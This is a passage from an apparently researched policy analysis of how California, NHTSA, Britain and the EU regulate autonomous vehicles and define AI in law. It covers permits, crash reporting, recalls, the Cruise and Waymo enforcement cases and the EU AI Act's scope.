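The 2026 rules may make the next dispute easier for the state. An earlier version, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), covered test cars whose technology made them "capable" of Level 3 or above. The new definition covers vehicles "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at those levels. To decide whether a car meets it, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media. This resembles the case-by-case judgement that Casey and Lemley recommend. A manufacturer that tells buyers its car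 will soon drive itself could be giving the DMV evidence that it needs a permit. But the definition still requires a car to be capable of operating without a person monitoring it, and Tesla could continue to deny that its cars are.

### Disengagement reports

Companies with testing permits had to report every year how many miles their cars had driven themselves and how often the system had disengaged, either because the technology failed or because the test driver took over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

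The Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles for 2019, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or about one every 13,200. Baidu's rate was lower, but three more disengagements would have made it higher than Waymo's.

A larger sample would not have solved the problem, because companies chose where to test and when their drivers should take over. A car on quiet suburban roads faces fewer difficulties than one in central San Francisco. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt reports more disengagements than one that lets the car carry on, but its test is probably safer. Once people used the number to compare companies, those that intervened least had the advantage.

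The reporting duty also ended at deployment, so a company had to report when trained employees took control of a prototype, but not when a car carrying paying passengers failed.

The DMV dropped the reports in 2026. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they included routine and precautionary takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had asked for the change, partly to reduce paperwork. They now report three kinds of event, along with the miles they drive:

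- Immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
- System failures that make a test driver take over.
- Hard braking by test cars on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

A car counts as braking hard if it slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Half a second of braking at 6 metres per second squared therefore counts, but at 5.5 it does not, because the car slows by only 2.75 metres per second. Like Europe's message count, this is a behavioural definition that a computer can apply. Companies have more room for judgement over system failures, since they must decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. The hard-braking figures will still need careful interpretation, because braking hard is sometimes the right response, such as when a car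 avoids a child.

### Cruise and the missing seconds

According to the Assembly paper, the DMV had acted against the permits of only two autonomous-vehicle companies before 2026. The first was Pony.ai, whose driverless test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. A tiny rounding error had caused the software to treat the car's apparent position as wrong. The system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit.

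The second was Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, allowed Cruise to run paid rides around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal power was to suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

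On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise's video had ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

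The DMV could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Unlike prosecutors in spoofing cases, it did not have to prove a crime or wait for a lawsuit. But it relied on Cruise to tell it what had happened, and it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV published draft rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the largest change to who may apply: vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more, previously banned, can now qualify for permits. Driverless lorries still may not carry hazardous materials or bulk liquids, or do household removals. They also may not use local roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places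 such as depots and warehouses.

Companies must now test a car for 50,000 miles with a driver before testing it without one, and for another 50,000 driverless miles before deploying it. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles at each stage, at least 100,000 of them in California.

Testing over these distances can reveal frequent faults but provides little evidence about rare, deadly ones. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. A lorry ten times as deadly would cause about 0.06 deaths in 500,000 miles, so it would very probably complete that distance without killing anyone. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It did not prescribe a single technical standard for this because none covers the whole field.

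The DMV can now also restrict a company's operations without shutting it down. It can limit the number of vehicles, where and when they run, their speed and the weather they drive in, or require a person on board. It can now order a fleet cut like the 50% one Cruise accepted voluntarily in 2023.

Other provisions cover cars that get in the way. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area for an emergency, companies must direct their cars out of it within two minutes. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026), published in October, describes a further rule that penalises companies whose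 cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

### Notices instead of tickets

For years, police could not ticket driverless cars for traffic violations as they do human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and let it go, explaining that their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Har, 2025, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*).

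The legislature had already passed a remedy, AB 1777, in 2024. The original bill would have let police ticket the company. According to Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, legislators weakened it late in the process, so police can only issue a notice of noncompliance.

Police have been able to issue notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance since 1 July 2026. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. The company does not have to answer the allegation by then, though the DMV can ask for video and driving data. A company that fails to forward a notice may lose its permit.

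According to the Assembly paper, the rules set no penalty for the violation itself. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the agency depends on the accused company to report it. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had asked the DMV to make notices as easy to issue as ordinary tickets, so that extra work would not deter officers.

Notices could become a better measure than disengagements because police officers, rather than the company's own staff, would record the bad driving. A notice may also be more informative than a human driver's ticket, since cars in a fleet share software and others may repeat the mistake. But in early December 2026, five months after the scheme began, there appeared to be no published count of notices and no reported penalty from one.

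### Waymo and the freeways

The state's most visible action since April was to bar Waymo from running driverless trips on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November, after earlier fixes had failed to stop cars from entering roadworks.

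The DMV called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The April rules define that phrase as a condition likely to cause severe injury if the agency waits for an investigation to finish. Waymo replied that the incident on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated". It also points to a 95% reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. If that figure is right, it is a reason to keep the cars on city streets, but it does not answer a complaint about one recurring fault on freeways.

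Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, including areas in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the DMV has no authority. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the areas. Waymo's trips on ordinary streets continued, as did its freeway tests with trained drivers. To resume the freeway trips, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

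### California's permits on the five tests

The 2012 definition has covered every kind of robotaxi so far because it depends on what a system can do, not how it was built. But it misses the most capable Level 2 cars, which can do nearly all the driving while an ordinary customer supervises. As Level 2 systems improve, more of the risk may come from cars that need no permit.

The DMV has made two major revisions to its 2014 rules, in 2018 and 2026. Most of the changes were to the conditions attached to permits, though the 2026 version also reworded who needs one. The delay in expanding the DMV's enforcement powers did more damage. It was obvious by August 2023 that the DMV had too few milder penalties, but it didn't add more until April 2026.

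Uber tried to avoid the permit requirement by relabelling its cars. That failed within a week, but it could still avoid the requirement by leaving the state. Tesla has stayed outside the requirement by keeping a driver responsible. Whether that counts as avoidance depends on how closely customers actually supervise the car, which the definition does not measure.

Neither dispute led to a court ruling on what "autonomous" means, because Uber gave way and the DMV accepted Tesla's classification. The 2026 definition refers to design goals, so the question could reach court if the DMV uses that definition against a manufacturer that insists its product is Level 2.

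California requires permits and test mileage before public use, so it checks a robotaxi earlier than the FAA checks most drones. Suspensions and restrictions came after something had gone wrong, but not always after an injury. Cruise lost its permits three weeks after its car dragged a woman along the road. Waymo lost its freeway access six days after the Route 101 incident, in which nobody was hurt.

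## Crash reports, recalls and driving standards for automated vehicles, 2016–2026

Tesla stayed outside California's permit system because its customers have to supervise the software. Federal rules cover the same cars based on their crashes and how they drive. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, without needing approval before sale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA tests some cars afterwards, investigates defects and oversees recalls.

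### Google's car and the foot brake

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how to certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Federal rules defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car had no such person. Google suggested several ways to read the rules, such as ignoring provisions that mention a driver or treating the software as the driver.

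In its reply the following February, NHTSA (2016) accepted the software as the driver. The agency reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

Google still could not certify its design. One standard required a foot control to activate the brakes, and treating the software as the driver did not satisfy that requirement. Another required a manual way to cancel the turn signal and a headlamp switch worked by the driver's hand or foot. A third required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA agreed that the software could be the driver here too, but had no test for whether a light is visible to a computer. NHTSA advised Google to ask for exemptions while it considered new rules.

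Defining "driver" was easier than dealing with the fact that some standards specified how a person must operate the car, as well as what the car must do. A car without a brake pedal can still stop within a required distance, but it cannot meet a standard that requires a foot-operated brake.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the aim is to keep the same performance requirements and remove the "design-restricting elements" (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

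On 3 September 2026, without waiting for the new rule, Tesla put a few Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla had certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), to examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply. Deciding that a standard does not apply is close to the first reading Google had suggested.

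### The crash-reporting order

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes, a duty triggered by an incident. It served the order on 108 carmakers, software firms, ride-hailing companies and others, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

A crash counts if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Without this margin, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control back a second before impact. The margin also brings in crashes that the software did not cause. In 2026, crash investigators found that a Tesla driver who hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB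 Says*. As with the SEC's large-trader form, including too many cases does little harm.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) covers automated driving systems (SAE Level 3 and above) and Level 2 driver assistance, and gives a separate reason for each. Automated driving systems change what a vehicle is and may fail in new ways. Driver assistance divides the work between car and person in an unfamiliar way, and drivers may rely on it too much. The agency also noted that a software update can change either kind of system after sale.

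The levels still affect what companies must report, and NHTSA has amended the reporting rules three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The table shows the deadlines in the other versions, counted from when the company learns of the crash.

| In force from | Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Only an air bag or a tow-away | Minor crashes, Level 3 and above |
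|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 1 day | 1 day | Monthly |
| May 2023 | 1 day | 5 days | Monthly |
| June 2025 | 5 days | 5 days, with tow-aways only for Level 3 and above | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because its staff often did not follow up for several days, and companies usually phoned about the worst crashes anyway. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as engagement. The order was issued in April 2025 and lasts three years. In May 2026, after receiving 14 public comments, the agency decided to keep it unchanged.

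### What the reports can show

The order now names 106 companies. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) estimates that they will file about 9,574 reports a year. About 3,704 of these would be first reports of crashes involving driver assistance, a figure the agency calls a high estimate, and 5,425 would be first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. The rest would be updates.

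These figures do not show which system is safer, because companies do not have to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. If one company has 50 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 20 in 1 million, the second has four times the crash rate, but the public data show only the crash counts, 50 and 20.

Companies also differ in how many crashes they learn about. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet closely, but a carmaker that sells Level 2 cars may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. A company can therefore reduce its reported crash count by collecting less data, although the order requires it to report crashes it learns of from any source, including the news.

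A company with good data links can still report crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Late reports can now cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

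Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Those are the details an outsider would most need to judge the cause. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described more deaths in the federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

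### Recalls of software

A car can meet every standard and still have a defect that its manufacturer must fix. The law protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. Because this wording does not specify what kind of part must fail, it covers software as well as wheels. Two appeals court rulings against General Motors in the 1970s broadened the law's reach further. One, about pickup trucks, held that failures due to foreseeable misuse can count as a defect. The other held that the law exists to prevent serious injuries before they occur.

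The first ruling was the basis for much of what NHTSA did about Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver-assistance system. In August 2021 the agency began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles or equipment at emergency scenes, injuring 17 people and killing one. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which drivers' foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part. Tesla did not accept the analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about 2.03 million cars, nearly all it had sold in the country.

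The recall was an update sent over the internet that made the warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent and suspended the steering feature for people who repeatedly ignored them. It did not change how the car handled an emergency scene. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

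Other recalls have corrected the driving itself, sometimes before anyone was hurt.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened first | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2022, rolling through stop signs | 53,822 | No known crashes | Tesla disabled the feature |
| Tesla, 2023, Autopilot | About 2.03 million | At least 13 fatal crashes | Warnings and limits on inattentive drivers |
| Waymo, 2024, a towed pickup | 444 | Two minor collisions, no injuries | Software predicts the path of towed vehicles better |
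| Waymo, 2025, stopped school buses | 3,067 | Illegal passing, no reported injuries | Software changes how cars respond to the buses |

In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Waymo finished updating its fleet in January. The recall it filed in February required no further repairs, but it put the fault and the remedy on public record. By July 2026 Waymo had also recalled thousands of vehicles because its cars had driven through roadworks at speed.

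The rolling-stop recall is the clearest example of a rule about conduct. Tesla had deliberately programmed cars to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, as many people do. The defect was that this broke traffic law, and NHTSA did not have to show that anyone had been hurt.

### Full Self-Driving and red lights

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of the incidents, the car ran a red light or entered a lane for oncoming traffic.

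Six of the crash reports described Teslas that entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that junction.

NHTSA accepted Tesla's Level 2 label and asked whether the driver had a fair chance to supervise. If a car that has stopped at a red light suddenly moves off, an attentive person may not be able to brake in time. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, the agency asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash and how many miles had been driven with the software on, a figure missing from the crash reports.

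NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2024 into four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved to a fuller engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) says the software may fail to detect when its view is too poor, and so fail to warn the driver.

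### Britain's careful and competent driver

American regulators look for defects in cars already on the road, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires an authority to approve a vehicle as self-driving first. To be approved, the vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. As in California, a car that needs constant supervision does not meet this definition.

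The Act requires ministers to write safety principles for deciding whether an automated vehicle is safe enough. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. British courts already use nearly the same phrase for human drivers, who commit careless driving if they fall below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver.

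The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on. Marketing an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself is an offence under the Act, whereas California had to rely on its general rules on misleading advertising to argue this point.

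The standard is hard to apply. One way to apply it is to compare crash rates. Roughly one person dies for every 200 million miles driven in Britain, so a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. Injuries are far more common, at roughly one for every 2.5 million miles, so comparing injury rates takes much less driving. But these averages include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a system could beat the average and still be less safe than a careful driver.

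Another way is to test the software against a model of a good driver in a set situation, such as when a car travelling 10 metres per second slower cuts in front. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping contains such a model.

1. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres.
2. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared. Matching the other car's speed uses up roughly another 9.5 metres.
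3. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres.

The model driver would avoid a crash if the gap was 25 metres but not if it was 15 metres, so software that crashes at 25 metres does worse than the model. The model's weakness is that it only reacts. A careful person might notice the other car drifting and slow down earlier, but that kind of foresight is difficult to put into a formula.

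The government plans to pilot self-driving taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. There is therefore no record yet of how the authorisation standard works in practice.

### An American driving test

NHTSA now plans a driving standard of its own. OMB, the White House budget office, lists a rule under which NHTSA would identify and test "behavioral competencies" for automated driving systems. NHTSA would first ask for public comment, and Morrison wants to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

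Morrison says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. American law also requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, so a general duty to drive like a careful person would probably not qualify. Fixed tests address the complaint that conduct rules give too little warning, but a developer could tune its software to the published tests, and the car might still do badly in situations they leave out. Britain's wording covers those situations but leaves a company less sure whether its vehicle complies.

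In the meantime, NHTSA relies on persuasion for some problems. In July 2026 Morrison told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

### The driving rules on the five tests

The recall power has worked best for new versions of the technology. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from a company called comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 others, according to Lambert (2026), *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. NHTSA needed no new rule to open the investigation. The older safety standards did much worse, because they referred to feet and hands and so excluded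 designs that might have been just as safe.

NHTSA has amended the crash-reporting order three times in four years, mainly to change deadlines and drop minor crashes. It has never had to change the order's coverage of automated driving and driver assistance. By contrast, the agency took more than ten years after its letter to Google to propose removing the brake pedal requirement.

If a company classifies a driving system as Level 2, it does not need California's permits for that system, but it must still report crashes to the federal agency, from a shorter list. Companies have sometimes put systems in the wrong category, and the agency is working with them to correct the data, but it received the reports either way. A company can avoid the federal reporting order more easily by knowing less about its own cars than by changing a system's category.

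Older court rulings on defects support NHTSA's approach to software, but Tesla and Waymo agreed to their recalls, so no judge had to decide when a program's driving is unreasonably risky. No one has yet challenged the planned American tests or the British standard in court.

Crash reports by design follow harm, but they can prevent later crashes. The Autopilot recall came more than two years after the investigation began and after several deaths. NHTSA can act sooner when someone notices bad driving before it causes a crash. In October 2026 it began reviewing a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents and no crashes, and the petition's evidence included three links to video footage.

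## Defining artificial intelligence in law, 2019–2026

NHTSA could investigate openpilot without deciding whether it was artificial intelligence. Lawmakers who set out to regulate AI as such had to define it first, and many of them borrowed from the principles on AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in May 2019. These were the first AI principles agreed between governments, and they described an AI system as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have defined.

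That wording covers a thermostat. This did little harm in 2019, because the principles were not binding.

### From a list of techniques to one verb

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed an AI Act with fines attached. Its draft defined AI as software that produces outputs for human-defined objectives and that developers had built with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three groups:

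- machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based methods, which reason from facts and rules that experts have written down;
- statistical approaches, including Bayesian estimation (updating a probability as evidence comes in), together with search and optimisation.

The list of techniques in the EU's 2021 draft AI Act was easy to apply, because developers know which techniques they have used, but it covered much ordinary software. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019, revised after the draft appeared) calls the term AI an "empty shell" in the proposal. Schuett thought the law's scope was really set by the annex of techniques and a separate annex of high-risk uses. In his view, critics who feared for every user of Bayesian statistics had misread the draft, since it imposed almost no obligations on software unless its use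 was also in the second annex.

The EU's national governments, meeting as the Council, narrowed the definition in December 2022 to separate AI more clearly from simpler software. They deleted the annex of techniques and dropped the statistical group. Their text defined AI as systems with some autonomy that infer how to reach their objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

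In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, partly because of chatbots. A model like ChatGPT learns some of its objectives from imitating human text and from people's feedback on its answers, so the OECD replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. It also added "content" to the list of outputs, to make clear that text and image generators count, and specified that a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, closely follows the new OECD wording. The techniques now appear only in recital 12, an explanatory passage.

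### Seven elements

The European Commission published the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) in draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them that July. They divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements.

| Element | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | No software at all |
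| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Systems that people control entirely by hand |
| May adapt after deployment | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Almost nothing |
| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
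| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Very little |

Whether a system meets the definition depends almost entirely on the fifth element, inference, which the guidelines call a "key, indispensable condition". Engineers usually say a model performs inference when it turns an input into an output, and in that sense most programs infer something. The Commission reads "infers how to" more broadly, to include how a system derives its model from data or encoded knowledge during development. In practice, Article 3(1) therefore depends heavily on how a system was built, although it appears to test what the system can do.

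Four programs show where the line falls.

A bank employee writes a spreadsheet formula that rejects any loan applicant whose income is less than three times the repayment. The formula decides without further human help, but it is not AI because a person wrote the whole rule. The guidelines class ordinary spreadsheet software as basic data processing.

The bank then fits a logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, to its records of past loans. The method finds a weight for each fact about a borrower, adds up the weighted facts to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If it finds z = 1 − 0.05 × income + 0.1 × debt, with both in thousands of euros, an applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 scores 0, which means a 50% chance of default. An applicant who earns €60,000 with the same debt scores −1, which means a chance of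 about 27%.

A bank's credit-scoring regression learns its weights from data, which is what recital 12 of the EU AI Act means by machine learning. Yet the European Commission's guidelines exclude "linear or logistic regression methods" from the definition of an AI system because, although they can infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing. The passage concerns systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, so it is unclear whether it also covers a regression that scores borrowers. If it does, replacing the regression with a neural network trained on the same records could bring the bank's software under the Act, although a rejected applicant might notice no difference.

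The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, so a technique could fall outside the definition as it ages. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy on the same tendency in ordinary speech: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead, assumes that the opponent will always find the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result, a method called minimax. Programmers write the formula that scores each position, for example by giving nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, worked largely this way. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system exclude such a program as a "classical heuristic" because it need not learn from data. But they also count "search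 and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, and minimax is a search method. A program that taught itself chess by playing against itself is clearly covered.

A language-model agent that reads a customer's emails and books travel meets every element of the definition. Its model learned from data by predicting the next word, the agent chooses its own steps, and its decisions change what happens on other companies' websites.

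The definition is thus easiest to apply to the newest of the four, and the hard cases are decades old. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically, so they do not settle those cases. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively.

### Sorting by use

The European Commission expects the vast majority of systems that meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI to face no regulatory requirements under the Act, because the demanding duties depend on how a system is used. Apart from a short list of prohibited practices, the heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

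The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. The second is when the system serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or law enforcement. A provider can avoid the second classification by documenting that its system poses no significant risk and does only something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. Lighter transparency duties apply to chatbots and AI-generated content.

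The chess program would therefore trigger no obligations even if it counted as AI. The definition matters for the bank's software, because scoring borrowers is a listed use and the method is so simple that it may not count as AI. The same is true of a simple statistical tool for ranking job applicants. Schuett argues that such a tool poses less risk than one that uses supervised learning (training on labelled examples). That may be true of hidden bias, since a short formula is easier to read than a neural network, but a crude formula can still reject good candidates across thousands of decisions.

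Until 2026 one duty depended on the definition alone. Every company that provided or used an AI system had to ensure that its staff had sufficient "AI literacy".

### Systems without a single use

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends. This assumes that each system has a particular use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council of the EU settled its position on the draft Act. ChatGPT could write a birthday poem, rank CVs or explain a blood test, and OpenAI had not chosen among these uses.

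The Council proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and leaving the details to the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for makers of "foundation models", the large models on which such systems are built, regardless of how the models were used. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models.

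The compromise of December 2023 put general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Their makers must document them and publish a summary of the training content, among other things. Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" must do more, and a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

So the negotiators still classified finished systems by use, but added a different trigger for the models inside them. Schuett had foreseen part of the difficulty. He wrote that listing applications would be less useful for an AI that could match humans across a wide range of tasks, and that lawmakers should look to capabilities instead. ChatGPT fell well short of that level in 2022 but was already general enough to make such a list less useful.

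The chapter on models did not specify when a general-purpose system becomes high-risk. The Commission issued draft guidelines on this in 2026, summarised by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the category with a blanket clause forbidding high-risk uses if its examples or marketing make those uses feasible and foreseeable. It must exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials. An agent is assessed as a whole, even if each of its steps would be harmless alone. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow.

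This resembles California's 2026 rule on automated vehicles, which lets the DMV look beyond the manufacturer's own label. But it still relies more on documents than the drone rules do, because it depends on what a provider has written and shown as well as what its customers do.

### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in July 2026 the Parliament and Council adopted an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

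| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates that will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

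*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that without the standards, companies would have had to prove compliance before the benchmarks were finished. The Act's breadth was not the main reason for the delay, though it may have contributed indirectly, because the standards must serve products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. The legislators did not give breadth as a reason, and they left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged.

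They did adjust the scope in three other places. They rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, so a feature that saves the user time does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone. They also moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own safety law. The literacy duty, which depended on the definition alone, was among the first to be weakened, after companies objected that a strict version did not suit every kind of provider and user. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level.

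The amendment also brought back a list of techniques. This list, the new Annex XIV, sorts AI systems by technology so that authorities can record which kinds each independent assessor is competent to check. One code covers "search and optimisation", the family that includes the excluded chess program, and another covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The list does not affect what counts as AI, so an outdated entry would do less damage than one in the 2021 annex would have.

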